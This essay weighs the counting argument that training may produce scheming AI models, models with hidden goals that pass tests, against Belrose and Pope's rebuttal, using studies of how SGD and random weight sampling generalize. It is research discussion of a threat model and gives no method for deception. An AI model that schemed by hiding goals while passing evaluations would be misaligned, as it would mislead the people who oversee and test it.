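The 992 training problems fix only 992 of the answers, so about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 mappings fit them perfectly. If training picked one of these mappings with equal probability, the network would get a new problem right once in 19,999 tries, and its chance of getting more than half of the new problems right would be below 1 in 10^184,000,000. But the trained networks did generalize to new problems. Under equal-probability sampling, larger networks should also generalize worse, because they can express more functions, but wider networks usually generalize better.

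Networks can memorize their training data without generalizing if the loss encourages it. Goldstein and colleagues showed this by adding a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out data. The resulting classifiers fitted their training images almost perfectly but were less than 53% accurate on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. Some were close in weight space to the path ordinary SGD took to a network with 98.5% accuracy.

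Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. For a die landing on six, it gives a probability of one sixth if we count faces, but one half if we count "six" and "not six".

### What the parody leaves open

The parody shows that this way of counting can go badly wrong, but it doesn't show that schemers are unlikely. Researchers know that networks generalize from testing them on new examples similar to the training data. A network that had only memorized its training data would fail this test, but a schemer would pass it. The success of deep learning is therefore much better evidence against overfitting than against scheming.

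Belrose and Pope go further and say that deep learning strongly favours networks that generalize the way people want. The hundred fine-tuned BERT models that misread nearly every passive sentence are a counterexample, at least outside the training distribution.

They answer Carlsmith's looser argument by saying that an equally loose argument would have predicted overfitting. A defender can reply that overfitting deserved some weight before anyone had evidence about it, and that the evidence has since settled the question for overfitting but not for scheming.

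Belrose and Pope also question whether goals are the right things to count. In the counting argument, a model has a separate place for its goal, which training could fill in many ways without changing the rest of the model. Belrose and Pope instead expect a model to learn habits that different situations trigger, and they regard its goal as a summary of the resulting behaviour. If so, training never picks from a list of goals. But they acknowledge that it is still an open question which habits will dominate in unfamiliar situations, and this is the question the counting argument was meant to answer.

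### Counting algorithms instead of functions

In the discussion that followed, Hubinger replied that he had never meant to count functions. He agreed that doing so is unsound and said a valid argument has to count algorithms, because some functions have many more implementations than others.

For example, suppose every program is 20 bits long, and the computer ignores any bits after the program's working part. If the shortest program for one function takes 5 bits, the other 15 can be anything, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 versions of it. If the shortest program for another function takes 12 bits, there are only 2⁸ = 256 versions. A program picked at random is 128 times as likely to be one of the 32,768 as one of the 256, although each group counts as only one function.

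The absurd prediction about addition also disappears when we count programs. A program that adds can be short, while one that memorizes the 992 training answers has to store them, which takes about 14,000 bits if it doesn't use the pattern in them. The program that adds leaves far more bits free to take any value, so it has far more versions.

Belrose and Pope's side of the discussion found this version of the argument even weaker. A draw by program length describes Solomonoff induction, an idealized learner that considers every possible program and no computer can run. They saw no reason to expect gradient descent to behave the same way. If one instead counts settings of a network's weights, the claim that more of them produce schemers is empirical and could easily be false. Hubinger said he had used program length only to show where the parody went wrong. He would have liked to count over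 weights, but thought researchers didn't understand weight space well enough.

The counting argument is incomplete without an estimate of how likely training is to produce each kind of model, because the number of possible goals doesn't determine that likelihood.

### Three random draws

The dispute involves three different ways to pick a solution at random, and they make different predictions.

| Random draw | How it works | What it predicts for addition |
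|---|---|---|
| Uniform over functions | Pick any mapping that fits the data, all with equal probability | Almost every new answer is wrong |
| By volume of weight space | Pick weights at random, and keep them if the network fits the data | It depends on how much of weight space each function occupies |
| By program length | Pick random bits, and keep them if they form a program that fits the data | The network adds, because adding takes a much shorter program than memorizing |

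Drawing weights uniformly differs from drawing functions uniformly because some functions occupy more of weight space than others. For example, if a single neuron computes relu(wx) and w is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, every negative w gives zero for all positive x. Half of the draws therefore produce the same function on positive inputs, while the rest produce many different slopes.

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) shows that choosing at random among weights that fit the training data can be enough for good generalization. If a random draw of weights is likely enough to produce the function that generated the data, most weight settings that fit a large enough training set also predict new examples well. The paper applies this result to data that a narrow network could have generated.

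A short calculation shows why. Let p be the probability that randomly chosen weights compute exactly the right function. A function that is wrong on at least a share ε of all inputs fits n randomly chosen examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. On average, such functions therefore make up at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ / p

of the draws that fit the data. If p is one in a million, and there are 500 examples, then at most about 7 in a million of the fitting draws will be wrong on 5% or more of inputs. For the uniform draw over all addition mappings, p is so small that even 100 million random examples would guarantee nothing.

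Researchers can test the draw by volume directly, by comparing it with gradient descent on the same data.

### How often SGD and a random draw find the same function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared SGD with random sampling in more detail than average accuracy allows. They defined a function as a network's full set of predictions on a small test set, usually 100 images. They then estimated how often SGD produced each function and how often randomly drawn weights would produce it, counting only networks that fit the training data.

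In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, to tell even digits from odd ones. They trained each network on 10,000 images and stopped as soon as it got every training image right. They say that a network of this kind could fit the training data and still produce any of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) possible labelings of 100 test images.

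A random guess at the weights would almost never fit 10,000 images, so they made the random draws from a distribution of network outputs instead. The outputs of an extremely wide network with random weights follow a joint normal distribution, known as a Gaussian process. They calculated how the training labels change this distribution and drew a million sets of test answers from the result.

SGD and random sampling mostly found the same functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the total for each method, and their probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. SGD misclassified an average of 1.88% of the test images, and random sampling misclassified 1.61%.

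More than half of the possible labellings get between 47 and 53 of the 100 images wrong, and only about one in 10²⁵ gets three or fewer wrong. SGD and random sampling nevertheless both returned accurate labellings almost every time, which is strong evidence that neither draws uniformly from the possible functions. Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of the bias towards good solutions is present in the architecture before training, and that SGD adds comparatively little.

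They found a similar correlation with several other optimizers, including Adam, and on pictures of clothes, film reviews and radar data about the upper atmosphere. Changing the architecture affected both methods in the same way. When they added max-pooling, a step that keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, the most accurate function they had found became more likely under both. The two methods agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

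### Limits of the comparison

The agreement depends on the test set being small. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent, as Jordan did in his 60,000 runs. Suppose two runs have a 30% chance of giving identical answers on 100 images. If the errors are independent, the chance for 10,000 similar images is 0.3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵³. Two runs can therefore count as the same function on a small test set and still differ on a larger one. Mingard and colleagues used small test sets because doubling the size roughly squares the number of samples needed.

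Mingard and colleagues also took their random draws from a formula for infinitely wide networks. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that such an approximation doesn't apply to practical networks. For some experiments, Mingard and colleagues needed a further approximation to calculate the probabilities, and the match was looser in those experiments.

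Some details of the optimizer also mattered. Mingard and colleagues tried the neural tangent kernel, a formula that approximates gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. The functions it produced accounted for only 65.8% of their SGD runs and did not include many that were fairly likely under both SGD and the random draw. Mingard and colleagues suspect the step size may be responsible for the difference.

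The experiments could not measure how often SGD finds rare functions. If training returned a particular bad solution once in ten million runs, a million runs would probably not produce it. Mingard and colleagues could calculate the probability of less accurate functions under the random draw, but could only conjecture that SGD behaves the same way. All their test images were also of the same kind as the training images, so the results provide little evidence about networks that differ only on unfamiliar inputs.

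### Guessing weights until they fit

A more direct test is to train a network without gradients. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* trained a standard image classifier with 11 gradient-based methods and two others. The accuracies differed, but all 13 networks generalized far better than a linear model.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, sampled networks directly by guess-and-check. Their method picks every weight at random between −1 and 1 and tests the network on the training examples. If the network gets any example wrong, the method discards all the weights and starts again. It therefore samples solutions in proportion to their volume in weight space, without any approximation about width.

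The experiments used a LeNet with more than 10,000 weights to classify images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 at a time. The training sets had between 2 and 32 images. Random sampling quickly becomes impractical on larger sets, because coin flips would label 16 two-class images all correctly once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 once in about 4.3 billion.

Networks found this way were about as accurate on new images as networks trained by SGD, and much more accurate than linear models. To explain this, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions that generalize well occupy far more of weight space than solutions that don't, so almost any method that fits the data will find a good one.

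Chiang and colleagues rescaled each network's weights and compared only networks that then had a similar training loss. Guess-and-check mostly found solutions with a higher loss, and they acknowledge that SGD would have done much better without this adjustment.

Chiang and colleagues also tried larger training sets with two other methods that use no gradients. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other tries random changes to the best network found so far. Both generalized about as well as SGD, but they say this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis. Both methods search step by step from a starting point, so they could have their own biases.

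### Later evidence that the optimizer matters

Peleg and Hein repeated the guess-and-check experiment and traced much of the apparent match between SGD and guess-and-check to the starting weights. They fitted 2,000 LeNets to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guess-and-check 82.8%. With standard starting weights, which are much smaller, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess-and-check hardly changed.

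The scale of the weights makes no difference to guess-and-check. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights in a layer by 5 multiplies the outputs by 5, so the highest output still belongs to the same class. But the scale makes a large difference to SGD, which takes smaller steps when the network is already confident. With the usual loss for two classes, the size of a step is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the correct class's output minus the wrong class's. That expression is 0.27 when m is 1 and 0.00005 when m is 10. Large starting weights make m large, so SGD almost stops as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. Peleg and Hein argue that the original study had in effect compared random networks with SGD runs that stopped too early.

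Guess-and-check still reaches about 83% accuracy from 16 images, far better than the 50% expected from drawing functions uniformly at random. The architecture therefore provides a good deal of the bias towards useful solutions. But SGD is much more accurate, so the best solutions take up only a small part of the space that fits the data, contrary to the volume hypothesis.

Wider networks generalized better with SGD, but about the same with random weights. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helped random networks too. Peleg and Hein attribute the conflict to how the earlier study rescaled the loss, which makes networks of different widths hard to compare. Greater depth worsened generalization about equally with both methods, so they attribute that effect to the architecture.

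Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that whether gradient descent is needed can depend on the shape of the network. They studied matrix factorization, a simple stand-in for a neural network, in which a model fills in a table of numbers from partial measurements. The table has low rank, meaning its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. The model represents the table as a product of several weight matrices.

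A 2 × 2 table illustrates the result, though it is much simpler than the proofs. Suppose the first row is (1, 2) and the second is (2, ?). If the table has rank one, the second row is a multiple of the first, so the missing number is 4. Now suppose the table is a product of two matrices with random weights. Each entry is a sum of many random terms, and as the matrices get wider, the four entries become independent, so knowing three of them doesn't help predict the fourth. But a product of many random matrices of fixed width is usually close to rank one, which makes 4 a likely answer.

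Alexander and colleagues prove that, for linear networks and some nonlinear ones, guess-and-check gets worse as width increases, until it does no better than choosing weights at random without using the data. They also prove, for linear networks only, that guess-and-check improves as depth increases, until it generalizes perfectly. In their experiments, gradient descent generalized well at every width and depth they tried.

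The width theorem doesn't contradict the results of Mingard and colleagues, though both concern very wide networks. A wide ReLU network with random weights tends to give similar images similar outputs, so the labels of some images carry information about the labels of others. The unknown entries of the table have no such similarity to the known ones.

*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) proves a theorem about random solutions. It tests its predictions with guess-and-check instead of SGD, because SGD may favour particular regions of the set of solutions.

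Sampling by volume is therefore a useful first approximation to training on some tasks but a poor one on others. The guess-and-check experiments used at most a few dozen images, and Mingard and colleagues used small networks on two-class problems. None of these studies compared the two methods on a language model, where the question about goals would arise.

### What agreement between runs can test

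Agreement between independent runs is much easier to measure than the volume of a solution, but it answers a narrower question. If training returns solution i with probability pᵢ, and each run is a separate draw, the chance that two runs return the same solution is

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

The table gives this chance for several sets of probabilities.

| Possible solutions | Chance that two runs agree |
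|---|---|
| 1,000 solutions, all equally likely | 0.001 |
| Two solutions, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.82 |
| One solution with probability 0.9, and 1,000 others that share the remaining 0.1 equally | 0.81 |

Frequent agreement between runs rules out the first row but not the others, in which the draw strongly favours one solution. Runs would also agree often if training weren't like a random draw and the optimizer steered nearly all of them to the same solution. To distinguish these two explanations, researchers have to compare how often each solution appears under different methods, as Mingard and colleagues did.

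The last two rows have almost the same value, although the second row allows one alternative and the third allows 1,000. Agreement between pairs of runs hardly depends on the number of rare solutions, because the squares of small probabilities are tiny. There could therefore be many possible bad goals without any visible effect on how often runs agree.

The result also depends on what counts as the same solution. The hundred BERT models fell into clusters of 88 and 12. If those shares are the true probabilities, two new runs would land in the same cluster 79% of the time, even though their answers to individual questions would differ. Combining two groups of solutions with probabilities p and q cannot lower the chance of agreement, because (p + q)² is at least p² + q².

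This matters most when a test can't distinguish two solutions. If half of all runs classify the coloured shapes by colour and half by shape, every pair of runs agrees on familiar objects, but only half of the pairs agree once the colours are swapped. A test on familiar inputs would also fail to distinguish goals that lead to different behaviour only on unfamiliar ones.

### From ten runs to the next

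Suppose that researchers do have a test that separates the solutions, and that ten runs out of ten go by colour. Let p be the unknown probability that a run does this. If every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the eleventh run will also go by colour is

∫p¹¹dp / ∫p¹⁰dp = (1/12)/(1/11) = 11/12,

or about 92%, with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The probability that all of the next ten runs will go by colour is only 11/21, or about 52%. Ten matching runs are also fairly weak evidence against a rare alternative. If one run in ten goes by shape, ten runs will miss it 35% of the time.

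Treating every value of p as equally likely itself relies on the principle of indifference. Another common starting assumption gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, which raises the estimate for the eleventh run from 11/12 to 21/22. The choice of assumption matters less as the number of runs grows.

The calculation also assumes that the next run takes place under the same conditions, so it doesn't cover a larger model, a different optimizer or new training data.

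### Convergence as a sign of few good programs

The program-synthesis hypothesis holds that deep learning searches for simple, compositional programs. A search through so many possibilities might be expected to end somewhere different each time, but if only a small set of programs solves a task efficiently, different searches should keep finding members of that set. Engineers in separate traditions could arrive at the arch in the same way, because it is a good way to build a bridge. Convergence between training runs is therefore what the hypothesis implies, though it can seem to be evidence against it.

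On this reading, program search is compatible with convergence, and convergence suggests that few programs are effective. The hypothesis could still hold if runs found different programs from one family, as the modular addition networks did with their different frequencies.

It is less clear why runs would find only a small set of solutions. The task might allow few efficient ones, or gradient descent might reach some much more easily than others. Peleg and Hein's results suggest that the search method is at least part of the reason.

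Training time can also determine which solution a network learns. Power and colleagues showed in 2022 that a small transformer can memorize its modular addition examples first and learn to solve new ones only after much more training. Both solutions fit the training data, so random sampling from the solutions that fit would not explain why memorizing came first. Ten runs could all be memorizing early in training and all have switched to the general method later.
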